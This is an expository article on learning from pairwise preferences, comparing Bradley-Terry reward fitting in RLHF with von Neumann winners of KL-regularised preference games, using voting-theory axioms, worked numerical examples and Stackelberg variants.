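# Learning from Pairwise Preferences: Von Neumann Winners and KL-Regularised Preference Games

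## Pairwise preferences, cycles and two-player games

Learning from pairwise preferences trains a decision-making system without a numerical measure of success. A judge, usually a person, sees two outcomes and picks the better one, and an algorithm adjusts the system to produce the preferred kind of outcome more often. The method suits tasks such as summarising an article, where almost anyone can compare two attempts but nobody can write a good scoring formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to two independent papers of 2011. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage in which developers adjust a language model, already trained on a large body of text, to give answers that people like.

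Most systems that learn from pairwise preferences turn the comparisons into a score and then maximise it. This works if the preferences rank behaviours from worst to best, but a group's preferences sometimes don't. An alternative from game theory treats two candidate behaviours as opponents and looks for a behaviour that no opponent beats more than half the time, called the von Neumann winner.

### Policies, preferences and tasks of several steps

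Take a language model, a prompt $x$ and a few possible responses. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing among them. It may be randomised, in which case $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of giving response $y$. The preference function $P(y \succ y'\mid x)$ is the probability that a randomly drawn judge prefers $y$ to $y'$. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that it is antisymmetric:

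$$P(y \succ y'\mid x) = 1 - P(y' \succ y\mid x).$$

If 70% of judges prefer the first response, 30% prefer the second, and a response set against itself scores exactly 1/2.

The preference for policy $\pi$ over policy $\pi'$, written $P(\pi \succ \pi')$, is the expected preference for a response drawn from $\pi$ over one drawn from $\pi'$. Suppose judges prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability 0.8 and to $y_3$ with probability 0.4. A policy that always gives $y_1$ then beats an even mix of $y_2$ and $y_3$ with probability 0.6. With many prompts, the expectation also averages over the prompts.

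The standard model of a task with several decisions is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. An ordinary MDP also has a reward for each step. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, drop the reward and fix the number of steps at $H$. Each run produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions $(s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H)$. A Markov policy chooses each action based only on the current state, while a general policy may use the whole history. The judge compares finished trajectories, so the preference function takes two trajectories instead of two responses. Wang and colleagues also require both trajectories to come from actual runs, because people may judge artificial ones badly.

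Language generation fits either description. The state can be the text so far and the action the next token (a word or part of one), which the transition appends to the text. Alternatively, the whole response can be a single action, so $H = 1$.

### Fitting a score and maximising it

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe the usual route in its current form. It starts from a reward function $r(x,y)$, one number per response, and the Bradley-Terry model:

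$$P(y \succ y'\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The link function $\sigma$ converts a gap in reward into a probability of winning. With this logistic link, a gap of zero gives 1/2, a gap of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ gives 2/3, and a gap of $\log 9 \approx 2.20$ gives 9/10. One justification for the logistic form is a model in which a judge perceives each reward with some random error and picks whichever looks larger. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, this model gives the logistic formula exactly.

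Wang and colleagues allow other link functions, provided that the learner knows the function, that it equals 1/2 at zero and that its slope never falls below some positive constant. The slope condition matters because if $\sigma$ jumped straight from 0 to 1, the learner could infer the order of three outcomes from comparisons but not the gaps between them. However much data it had, it could not tell whether getting the middle outcome for certain is worth more than a coin flip between the best and the worst.

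To fit the reward, an algorithm searches for the function that makes the recorded choices most probable, that is, the one that maximises the sum of $\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs of a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. Only differences enter, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. A second stage then trains the policy:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \mu).$$

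Here $\mu$ is a reference policy, typically the model as it stood before this stage, and $\tau$ sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from it. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

Suppose $\mu$ gives two responses probability 0.5 each and $\pi$ gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)$ is $0.9\log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2 \approx 0.37$. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.51, so KL is not symmetric and therefore not a true distance. It is zero only when the distributions are the same, and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)$ is infinite when $\pi$ gives positive probability to a response that has probability zero under $\mu$.

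The penalised problem has an exact solution, $\pi(y) \propto \mu(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau}$. With the same even $\mu$ and rewards of $\log 9$ and 0, the best policy gives the better response with probability 0.9 at $\tau = 1$ and 81/82, or about 0.99, at $\tau = 0.5$. Without a penalty, the policy would always give the better response.

Even when the Bradley-Terry model holds perfectly, the policy with the highest average reward can lose a direct comparison to another policy. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, whose rewards are 0, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$. They allow only policies that give $y_1$ twice the probability of $y_2$. The policy $(2/3, 1/3, 0)$ has the highest average reward, about 0.73. Always giving $y_3$ earns only 0.69 but beats that policy with probability 50/99. This is only about half a percentage point above even, so the example shows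 that the two objectives differ in principle but hardly raises a practical concern.

### Why a score forces transitivity

Preferences are transitive if, whenever $y_1$ beats $y_2$ at least half the time and $y_2$ beats $y_3$ at least half the time, $y_1$ also beats $y_3$ at least half the time. Preferences determined by a score $r$ are always transitive. Since $\sigma$ is increasing and equals 1/2 at zero, the two premises mean $r(y_1) \ge r(y_2)$ and $r(y_2) \ge r(y_3)$. Therefore $r(y_1) \ge r(y_3)$, so $y_1$ beats $y_3$ at least half the time.

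The Bradley-Terry model assumes more than transitivity, because under it odds multiply. If $y_1$ beats $y_2$ at odds of 9 to 1, and $y_2$ beats $y_3$ at the same odds, then $y_1$ must beat $y_3$ at 81 to 1, or 98.8% of the time. If a population instead prefers $y_1$ to $y_3$ 95% of the time, its preferences are still transitive but don't fit the model.

A weaker requirement drops the formula and asks only that, in each pair, the response preferred by a majority get the higher score. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, with at least three responses and no ties, a reward meeting this requirement exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. If there is a cycle, the scores would have to fall at every step and still return to their starting value, which is impossible. If there is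 no cycle, the majority preferences sort the responses into a single list, and any scores that decrease down the list meet the requirement. Liu and colleagues also show that whenever a cycle of any length exists, so does a cycle of three responses, so the three-response case is the one to study.

Munos and colleagues build such a case out of three people, each of whom gives every response a score and prefers the higher one:

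| Response | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| $y_2$ | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| $y_3$ | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Suppose three people rank three responses from best to worst. Person 1 ranks them $y_3, y_1, y_2$, Person 2 ranks them $y_2, y_3, y_1$, and Person 3 ranks them $y_1, y_2, y_3$. Each person's preferences are consistent. If one of the three is chosen at random as judge, then $P(y_1 \succ y_2) = 2/3$, because Persons 1 and 3 prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. Similarly, $P(y_2 \succ y_3) = 2/3$ because of Persons 2 and 3, and $P(y_3 \succ y_1) = 2/3$ because of Persons 1 and 2. A reward for the group would need $r(y_1) > r(y_2) > r(y_3) > r(y_1)$, which is impossible.

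A Bradley-Terry model can still be fitted to this group, but the fitted rewards can mislead. Munos and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, the fit reproduces each response's average win rate against the distribution that supplied the data. If the three responses appear equally often, each has an average win rate of 1/2, so the fitted rewards are all equal and the model predicts even odds for pairs that really split two to one. If $y_1$ appears twice as often as each of the others, the average win rates become 12/24 for $y_1$, 11/24 for $y_2$ and 13/24 for $y_3$. The top score then goes to $y_3$ only because it beats the most common response in the dataset. If $y_2$ is the response that appears twice as often, the top score goes to $y_1$.

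Policies can form a cycle even when all judges agree. In another example from Munos and colleagues, the outcomes are the numbers 1 to 9, and every judge prefers the larger number. One policy draws evenly from {2, 4, 9}, another from {1, 6, 8} and a third from {3, 5, 7}. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. The three policies therefore can't be ranked by which beats which, even though the outcomes can be scored.

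*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes RLHF's inability to represent cyclic preferences as a critical limitation. How much this matters in practice depends on how often real preferences cycle, which is an empirical question. Cycles also raise the theoretical question of what to aim for when there is no single best response.

### Preferences as a game

Rock-paper-scissors has the same circular structure, and game theory has a settled answer for it. Roughgarden (2018), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, writes the game as a matrix $A$ of payoffs to the row player:

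| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The column player receives the negative of each entry, so the game is zero-sum. A pure strategy is a single row or column, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies. If the row player draws from $p$ and the column player independently draws from $q$, the row player's expected payoff is $p^\top A q = \sum_{i,j} p_i A_{ij} q_j$.

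A best response is a strategy with the highest average payoff against a given opponent. If the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper earns 1/4 on average, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 1/4, so paper is the best response. Some pure strategy is always among the best responses, because a mixed strategy's payoff is a weighted average of the pure strategies' payoffs and cannot exceed the largest of them.

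A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in pure strategies, since at least one player could always do better by switching moves. The players are in equilibrium when both choose each move with probability 1/3, because every move then earns zero on average and neither player can gain by changing strategy.

Such a pair exists in every finite zero-sum game, thanks to the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928:

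$$\max_p \min_q \; p^\top A q = \min_q \max_p \; p^\top A q.$$

On the left, the row player commits to a mixed strategy and the column player replies knowing it; on the right, the order is reversed. Moving first can be a disadvantage with pure strategies, but not with mixed ones. Roughgarden proves this using linear programming. The row player, moving first, chooses the distribution $p$ to maximise the guaranteed payoff $v$, subject to $v \le \sum_i A_{ij}p_i$ for every column $j$. The column player's problem has the same form with the inequalities reversed. The two problems are duals, so their optimal values are equal by the duality theorem of linear programming. This shared optimum is called the value of the game. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each strategy is optimal in its player's problem.

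Preferences define a game of nearly the same kind. One player picks a policy $\pi$ and receives $P(\pi \succ \pi')$; the other picks $\pi'$ and receives $1 - P(\pi \succ \pi')$. The payoffs add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum, and subtracting 1/2 from each payoff makes it zero-sum without changing either player's best responses. For the three-person cycle, this subtraction turns every off-diagonal entry into 1/6 or −1/6, which gives rock-paper-scissors with payoffs one-sixth as large, where $y_1$ is rock, $y_2$ is scissors and $y_3$ is paper. The policy that gives each response a third of the time therefore wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent, whereas a policy that always gives $y_1$ loses to $y_3$ two times in three.

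The value of a preference game is always 1/2. Both players have the same options, so whoever moves second can copy the first mover's policy and win half the time. The first mover therefore cannot guarantee a win rate above 1/2, but by the minimax theorem can guarantee 1/2. So some policy, possibly a randomised one, wins at least half the time against every policy, even when the preferences contain cycles.

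### Regret and learning by repeated play

Linear programming finds that policy when the matrix is small and known. But a language model has too many possible responses to list, and a learner that starts without the preference function has to learn it from comparisons. The main alternative is to have two learning algorithms play each other many times and measure each one's regret, which is the total payoff of the best fixed strategy in hindsight minus the total payoff the learner received.

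Suppose that over four rounds of rock-paper-scissors the opponent plays rock, rock, scissors, rock, and the learner plays rock, scissors, paper, paper. The learner's payoffs are 0, −1, −1 and 1, a total of −1. Playing paper in every round would have earned 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 2, the most of any fixed move. The learner's regret is therefore 2 − (−1) = 3, or 0.75 per round.

Good algorithms drive the regret per round towards zero against any opponent. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) presents a simple one, Hedge. Hedge keeps a weight for each of $N$ options and picks options with probability proportional to their weights. After each round it multiplies each option's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss that option would have incurred and $\eta$ is the step size. For losses between 0 and 1 and a well-chosen $\eta$, the expected regret after $T$ rounds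 is at most $2\sqrt{T \log N}$. With three options and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 210, or 0.021 per round.

When both players have low regret, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium. The payoffs they actually received cancel when their regrets are added. The remaining sum, divided by $T$, is the total amount the two players could gain by switching to best responses if each were playing the average of its past strategies. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) states that in zero-sum games, the average strategies therefore converge to a Nash equilibrium when total regret grows more slowly than $T$. If two copies of Hedge played the three-person preference game for 10,000 rounds, they could gain at most about 0.042 in total by switching from their average policies to best responses.

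The guarantee covers only the average strategies. As Munos and colleagues point out, the current strategies may keep circling the equilibrium without converging to it. This hardly matters in a game with three moves, because the average strategy is just three numbers. For a language model, playing the average means storing many past versions and drawing one at random for each response.

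## The von Neumann winner and what it promises

When two low-regret learners play a preference game against each other, their average policies approach a von Neumann winner. This is a policy $\pi^*$ such that

$$P(\pi^* \succ \pi) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

Checking the condition against single responses is enough, because the result against a randomised opponent is a weighted average of the results against each response the opponent might give. In the three-person cycle, the winner gives each response with equal probability and ties with all of them.

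### Why one always exists

Either player can copy the other, so the value of the game is 1/2. By the minimax theorem, some policy guarantees at least that much against every opponent, and such a policy is called a von Neumann winner. The argument requires only that the preferences be antisymmetric. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) extends it from single choices to whole policies by giving the matrix one row and one column per policy. Each entry is the average result when two policies face the same randomly drawn situation. The winner is then a probability distribution over policies, which is used by drawing one policy and following it.

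There may be several winners. If every judge is indifferent between all responses, for example, every policy is a winner. Two winners always tie with each other, since neither can lose, and any mixture of them is also a winner. Having several winners is rare, however. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) cites a 1997 theorem that there is exactly one winner whenever the number of judges is odd and each judge ranks the responses strictly.

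### Measuring how far a policy falls short

Algorithms only ever get close to a winner, so the theory needs a measure of closeness. Wang and colleagues use the duality gap of a pair of policies:

$$\mathrm{DGap}(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \max_{\pi} P(\pi \succ \pi_2) - \min_{\pi} P(\pi_1 \succ \pi).$$

The first term is the highest win rate any policy can achieve against $\pi_2$, and the second is the lowest win rate an opponent can force on $\pi_1$. The actual win rate $P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2)$ lies between the two, so the gap is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other's policy stays fixed. The gap is zero exactly when $(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ is an equilibrium.

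When both players use the same policy $\pi$, the two terms add up to 1 and the gap becomes $2\max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) - 1$. A policy is an $\epsilon$-approximate von Neumann winner if this gap is at most $\epsilon$, which means that no opponent beats it with probability above $1/2 + \epsilon/2$. In the three-person cycle, a policy that always gives $y_1$ loses to $y_3$ two times in three, so its gap is 1/3. If a policy instead gives $y_1$ with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.3, its strongest opponent is still $y_3$, but $y_3$ wins only 51.7% of the time and the gap is 1/30.

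### From voting theory to machine learning

The von Neumann winner is half a century older than its current name. Germain Kreweras published the idea in 1965 as a way of aggregating rankings, and Peter Fishburn proposed it independently in 1984. Voting theorists call it a maximal lottery. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) reports that economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have since rediscovered it or a variant.

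Kreweras's version used only the direction of each majority, so a 51% majority counted as much as a unanimous one. The version now standard in machine learning also uses the size of the majority. In a cycle of three options, using only directions always gives each option equal probability, while using sizes can give quite uneven probabilities.

Dudík and colleagues coined the term "von Neumann winner" for a problem in web search. A search engine can interleave two rankings of documents and learn from clicks which one a user prefers, without asking for a score. Most earlier work on this problem assumed that there is a Condorcet winner, which is what voting theorists call an option that beats every other more than half the time. No such option exists when the preferences at the top form a cycle, but when one does exist, it is also the only von Neumann winner.

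Dudík and colleagues tested the assumption on 136 ranking methods from a public Microsoft dataset, with simulated users who clicked like people looking for general information on a topic. The probability that one method beat all the others fell quickly as they compared more methods.

Another candidate for "best option" is the Borda winner, which has the highest average win rate against a randomly drawn opponent. In reward learning with a Bradley-Terry model, the response with the highest fitted reward is a Borda winner when opponents are weighted by how often they appear in the data. This is because the fit reproduces average win rates, and a higher fitted reward goes with a higher average win rate.

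The Borda winner can lose to another option in a majority vote. Suppose three judges rank A first, B second and C third, while two judges rank B first, C second and A third. A beats both B and C with probability 3/5, so A is the Condorcet winner and the von Neumann winner. But B beats C every time, so B's average win rate against the other two options is 0.7, compared with 0.6 for A, and B is the Borda winner. Without C, the Borda winner would be A, so adding an option that every judge ranks below B changes the winner from A to B.

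Dudík and colleagues construct a sharper example with five options. Each cell gives the probability, in per cent, that the row option beats the column option. The average includes each option's tie with itself.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 50 | 75 | 25 | 75 | 2.5 | 45.5 |
| Option 2 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 40 | 75 | 53 |
| Option 3 | 75 | 25 | 50 | 40 | 75 | 53 |
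| Option 4 | 25 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 75 | 54 |
| Option 5 | 97.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 44.5 |

Option 4 has the highest average and beats three of its four opponents, more than any other option. The von Neumann winner gives it zero probability and mixes options 1, 2 and 3 evenly. This mix ties with each of those three, beats option 4 with probability 51.7% and option 5 with probability 50.8%. Always choosing option 4 loses to option 1 three times in four. Disagreement this large seems to be rare. In samples from the search data, the von Neumann winner gave positive probability to at least one option with the most pairwise wins in over 99.9% of cases.

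A further guarantee covers groups of options. Suppose that every response in a set $S$ beats every response outside it by a majority. Voting theorists call the smallest such set the Smith set, and a von Neumann winner never leaves it. If a policy sometimes gave a response outside $S$, an opponent could play the same policy but redraw whenever the response fell outside. This opponent would tie whenever the original policy gave a response in $S$ and would win more than half the time otherwise, so the original policy would lose overall. (If the original policy never gave a response in $S$, any member of $S$ would beat it.)

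### Small changes in the population

Munos and colleagues argue that the von Neumann winner reflects a divided population better than the reward maximiser does. In their example, three types of judge compare three responses. Type 1 always prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, Type 2 always prefers $y_1$ to $y_3$, and Type 3 always prefers $y_3$ to $y_2$. Each type chooses at random on its other two pairs.

Let Type 1 make up a share $1/3 - \epsilon$ of the population and each of the other types $1/3 + \epsilon/2$. The population's preferences are then

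$$P(y_2 \succ y_1) = \tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}, \qquad P(y_1 \succ y_3) = P(y_3 \succ y_2) = \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{\epsilon}{4}.$$

This is rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs. In such a game, equilibrium gives each option a probability proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The margins above 1/2 are $1/6 + \epsilon/4$ between $y_2$ and $y_3$, the same between $y_1$ and $y_3$, and $1/6 - \epsilon/2$ between $y_1$ and $y_2$. They add up to 1/2, so doubling them gives the von Neumann winner:

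$$\pi^* = \left(\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2},\;\; \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2},\;\; \tfrac{1}{3} - \epsilon\right).$$

At $\epsilon = 0.01$ the probabilities are about 0.338, 0.338 and 0.323. At $\epsilon = -0.01$ they are 0.328, 0.328 and 0.343, so a shift of two percentage points in the share of Type 1 barely changes the policy. If the three responses appear equally often in the data, the same shift switches the reward maximiser from always giving $y_1$ to always giving $y_2$. The win rates of $y_1$ against the other two add up to $1 + 3\epsilon/4$, those of $y_2$ to $1 - 3\epsilon/4$, and those of $y_3$ to exactly 1, so $y_1$ has the highest reward for any positive $\epsilon$, however small, and $y_2$ has the highest for any negative $\epsilon$.

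The example slightly overstates the case, because the von Neumann winner moves smoothly only inside a cycle. With two responses and no cycle, it always gives the first one when 50.1% of judges prefer it and never when 49.9% do. The probabilities also don't track the sizes of the groups. As Type 1 becomes rarer, $y_3$ is the response that loses probability, even though Type 1 has no opinion on it.

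### Risky actions under a correct reward model

The two goals can also differ when a Bradley-Terry model describes the judges perfectly. Consider a task in which an action leads to one of three final states, with rewards of 0.847 for $s_1$, 0 for $s_2$ and −1.386 for $s_3$. The logistic formula then gives $P(s_1 \succ s_2) = 0.7$ and $P(s_2 \succ s_3) = 0.8$. Action $a$ leads to $s_1$ with probability 0.61 and to $s_3$ with probability 0.39. Action $b$ always leads to $s_2$. Comparing their outcomes gives

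$$P(a \succ b) = 0.61 \times 0.7 + 0.39 \times 0.2 = 0.505,$$

so the von Neumann winner always takes $a$. Yet the expected reward of $a$ is $0.61 \times 0.847 - 0.39 \times 1.386 \approx -0.024$, against 0 for $b$, so the reward maximiser always takes $b$. A comparison registers that $s_3$ is worse than $s_2$, but once a loss is nearly certain, making $s_3$ worse still hardly changes the result. An average reward keeps falling.

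The conflict is slight with these numbers, but it can be large. Let $s_1$ have a reward of 1, $s_2$ a reward of 0 and $s_3$ a reward of −10, and let $a$ lead to $s_1$ with probability 0.7 and otherwise to $s_3$. Judges still prefer the outcome of $a$ with probability 0.512, although the expected reward of $a$ is −2.3. A designer therefore can't rely on the von Neumann winner to avoid rare disasters. The conflict arises only when outcomes are random. As Wang and colleagues note, when each action leads to a fixed outcome and a score governs the preferences, the von Neumann winner is the policy with the highest reward.

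The first set of numbers adapts a proof by Wang and colleagues, with the two probabilities exchanged because they appear swapped in print. The proof was meant to show how much reward learning depends on the link function, but it also gives some support to the von Neumann winner. A different link function, with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3, produces the same preference probabilities for all three pairs of states. Under those rewards, $a$ has an expected reward of 0.005 and becomes the better action. Comparisons alone therefore determine which action is the von Neumann winner, but no number of them can determine which action has the higher expected reward.

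### Two axioms that single it out

Brandl and colleagues offer a more principled argument for the von Neumann winner. They consider rules that take a population's rankings and return one or more policies, and ask what such a rule should do when the population or the list of options changes.

Under their first axiom, population-consistency, a rule that would choose the same policy for each of two groups of judges should also choose it for the two groups combined. For example, the even mix is the von Neumann winner for the three judges of the earlier cycle, and also for three other judges who hold the reverse cycle. When the groups merge, every pair of responses ties, so every policy is a winner, including the even mix. In general, the merged group's preferences are a weighted average of the two groups' preferences, so a policy that wins at least half the time in each group also does so in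 the merged group.

A rule that looks only at majority directions, as Kreweras's did, can violate this axiom. Suppose that in a group of five judges, A beats B by 4 votes to 1, B beats C by 3 to 2 and C beats A by 3 to 2. In a group of three judges, B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each by 2 votes to 1. The rule gives A, B and C probability 1/3 each in both groups. When the groups are merged, A beats B by 5 to 3 and the other two pairs tie, so the rule gives B zero probability.

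The second axiom, composition-consistency, concerns near-duplicates. If someone adds a reworded version of a response, and every judge ranks the two versions next to each other, the probabilities of all other responses should stay the same. The rule should divide the original response's probability between the two versions as it would if they were the only options. In the even cycle, replacing $y_1$ with two versions leaves $y_2$ and $y_3$ at 1/3 each, and the version that most judges prefer takes the remaining 1/3. Replacing $y_1$ with three versions that form an even cycle would give each of them 1/9.

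The Borda winner fails this test. In the example with five judges and options A, B and C, every judge ranks B and C next to each other, yet adding C changes the Borda winner from A to B. Dudík and colleagues consider such failures particularly serious for machine learning, because a large class of policies may contain many that behave identically.

Brandl and colleagues prove that the rule returning all von Neumann winners is the only one that satisfies both axioms. No rule that returns options without probabilities can satisfy both. Some well-known randomised rules satisfy only one. Random dictatorship, which picks a judge at random and adopts that judge's first choice, is population-consistent. Cubing all the majority margins before solving the game gives a rule that is composition-consistent.

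The theorem has background conditions, so Wang and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they call the von Neumann winner the only solution that satisfies the two axioms. A rule must also respond continuously to the population, return a single policy in almost all cases, and treat any mixture of acceptable policies as acceptable. When there are two options and everyone prefers the same one, the rule must choose it. The original proof describes populations by fractions, and Brandl and Brandt extend it to finite groups of judges. They also show that their version requires infinitely many possible options. If the number of possible options is finite but at least five, some other rules satisfy both axioms, although any policy they select is still close to being a von Neumann winner.

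The axioms demand consistency across populations and menus. Whether the chosen policy makes people better off on average is a separate matter.

### Strength of preference

A judge who slightly prefers A counts as much as one who strongly prefers B. Suppose that 51% of judges value A at 0.1 and B at 0, while 49% value A at 0 and B at 1. If every judge always chooses the option they value more, A wins 51% of comparisons and the von Neumann winner always gives A. The average value of A is 0.051 and that of B is 0.49, nearly ten times as high.

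Fitting a reward doesn't help, since the fit is based on the same 51% and also ranks A first. Inconsistency in the judges' answers can help, because people with a weak preference may answer almost at random, and the comparisons then carry some information about the strength of preferences. Suppose each judge follows a personal Bradley-Terry model and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(y) - u(y')))$, where $u$ is that judge's utility, between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ measures how reliably a difference in utility decides the answer. At $\beta = 5$, the mild supporters of A choose it only 62% of the time, while the strong supporters of B almost never do. A now wins just 32% of comparisons, and the von Neumann winner always gives B.

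Distortion measures the worst case. It is the highest average utility that any response offers, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method chooses, at its largest over all populations. For the von Neumann winner, a bound on distortion takes only a few lines. Let $d$ be the utility of the most valuable response minus that of the response the winner gives, for a random judge. The winner loses to no response more than half the time, so the average of $\sigma(\beta d) - 1/2$ is at most zero. For positive $d$, this quantity is at least $(\sigma(\beta) - 1/2)\,d$. For negative $d$, it is no lower than $\beta d/4$. If $G$ is the average of the positive part of $d$ and $L$ the average size of the negative part, it follows that

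$$G \le K L, \qquad K = \frac{\beta/4}{\sigma(\beta) - 1/2}.$$

Utilities are never negative, so $L$ cannot exceed the winner's own average utility $U$. The most valuable response therefore has an average utility of at most $U + G - L \le U + (K-1)L \le KU$. $K$ is about 1.3 at $\beta = 2$ and 5 at $\beta = 10$, and is close to $\beta/2$ for large $\beta$. Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang, who brought distortion to preference learning in 2025, found the same growth rate and proved that no method using such comparisons can guarantee a slower one.

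So the objection has most force when judges answer reliably even on matters they hardly care about. The bound grows without limit as $\beta$ does. The reply also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds for each individual, which is weaker than assuming it holds for the whole population.

### Randomisation and the Stackelberg alternative

A von Neumann winner may have to randomise, because a policy that always gives the same response is a winner only if no other response beats it by a majority. In their 2025 work on the statistical limits of alignment, Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the winner randomises exactly when no response is preferred to all others by a majority. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, object that such randomness is undesirable where users need consistent and reliable answers.

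One reply is that the winner randomises only as much as the preferences require, which in practice is often very little. Brandl and colleagues cite a summary of 37 empirical studies, mostly of voting, which concluded that majority cycles are probably not widespread. Dudík and colleagues drew over a million preference matrices from their search data and found that no von Neumann winner gave positive probability to more than five options, and that the vast majority used one or three.

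Those figures may not apply to language models, which choose among far more responses. Brandl and colleagues report a simulation with 15 voters and a standard spatial model of political opinion, in which the chance of a Condorcet winner fell from 98% with three alternatives to 59% with 50.

Randomisation also matters more in some uses than in others. Brandl and colleagues accept that a lottery would be highly controversial for a presidential election, but find it natural for an internet radio station that keeps choosing songs for its listeners. A chatbot writing many birthday poems is more like the radio station than one giving dosage instructions is.

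Pásztor and colleagues avoid randomisation by letting the players move in turn. A Leader gives a response $y$, and a Follower sees it before giving a response $y'$. This is a variant of a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits before the other moves. Without any penalty for departing from a reference policy, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \omega(\cdot \mid y)}\big[P(y \succ y')\big],$$

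where $\omega$ is the Follower's policy. Since the Follower sees the actual response, randomising can't protect the Leader. Each response $y$ is worth $\min_{y'} P(y \succ y')$ to the Leader, who can always choose the response with the best worst case.

Suppose 40% of judges rank A, B, C in that order, 35% rank B, C, A, and 25% rank C, A, B. The majorities form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The von Neumann winner assigns probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 to A, B and C. The Leader always chooses A because its lowest win rate is 40%, against C, while the lowest is 35% for B and 25% for C. The Follower responds to A with C.

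The Follower is useful when a user can ask for another attempt. If the three groups are equally large, a user whose favourite is A has a 56% chance of seeing it within two draws from the von Neumann winner, and 70% within three. A Follower that always answers with the response that beats the previous one moves around the cycle. This raises the chances to 67% and 100%.

Pásztor and colleagues compared the approaches by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a preference model fitted to human ratings. Under that preference model, the Leader scored 50.3% against a policy trained to approximate the equilibrium of the simultaneous game, so the two were practically level. The Follower's revisions scored 59.4% against the same policy and 60.5% against the Leader's answers. The comparison somewhat favours the Follower, because each revision requires a second round of generation. In a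 larger test with an eight-billion-parameter model, revising raised the length-adjusted win rate on a chat benchmark from 35% to 45%, but lowered accuracy on a test of following precise instructions from 72% to 62%.

The drawback of the Leader's certainty is that it can settle on a response that loses to every alternative. Take the even three-way cycle and add a fourth response, $y_4$, which 49% of judges rank first and 51% rank last, with the cycle split evenly within both groups. Each of the first three responses wins only 1/3 of the time against the one that beats it, while $y_4$ wins 49% of the time against each of them. The Leader therefore always gives $y_4$, although a majority of judges prefer any of the other three. The von Neumann winner is an even mix of $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, with no weight on $y_4$.

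### What minorities get

The same example can also be used to criticise the von Neumann winner, because nearly half the judges like $y_4$ best and never get it. Munos and colleagues' argument about diversity applies to populations whose majorities form a cycle. If instead 51% of judges prefer one response to all others, the winner always gives that response, and the remaining 49% have no influence.

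Random dictatorship gives minorities more weight. In a population split 51 to 49 over two options, it chooses them with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49. But it satisfies fewer people on average. With a split of 80 to 20, following the majority gives 80% of judges their preferred option, while random dictatorship does so for $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ on average. Brandl and colleagues cite a 1977 comparison by Fishburn and William Gehrlein that also found majority rule better on expected voter satisfaction. Another drawback of random dictatorship, when there are many options, is that it gives some probability to any option that even one judge ranks first. The von Neumann winner gives no probability to a response if all judges prefer some other response to it.

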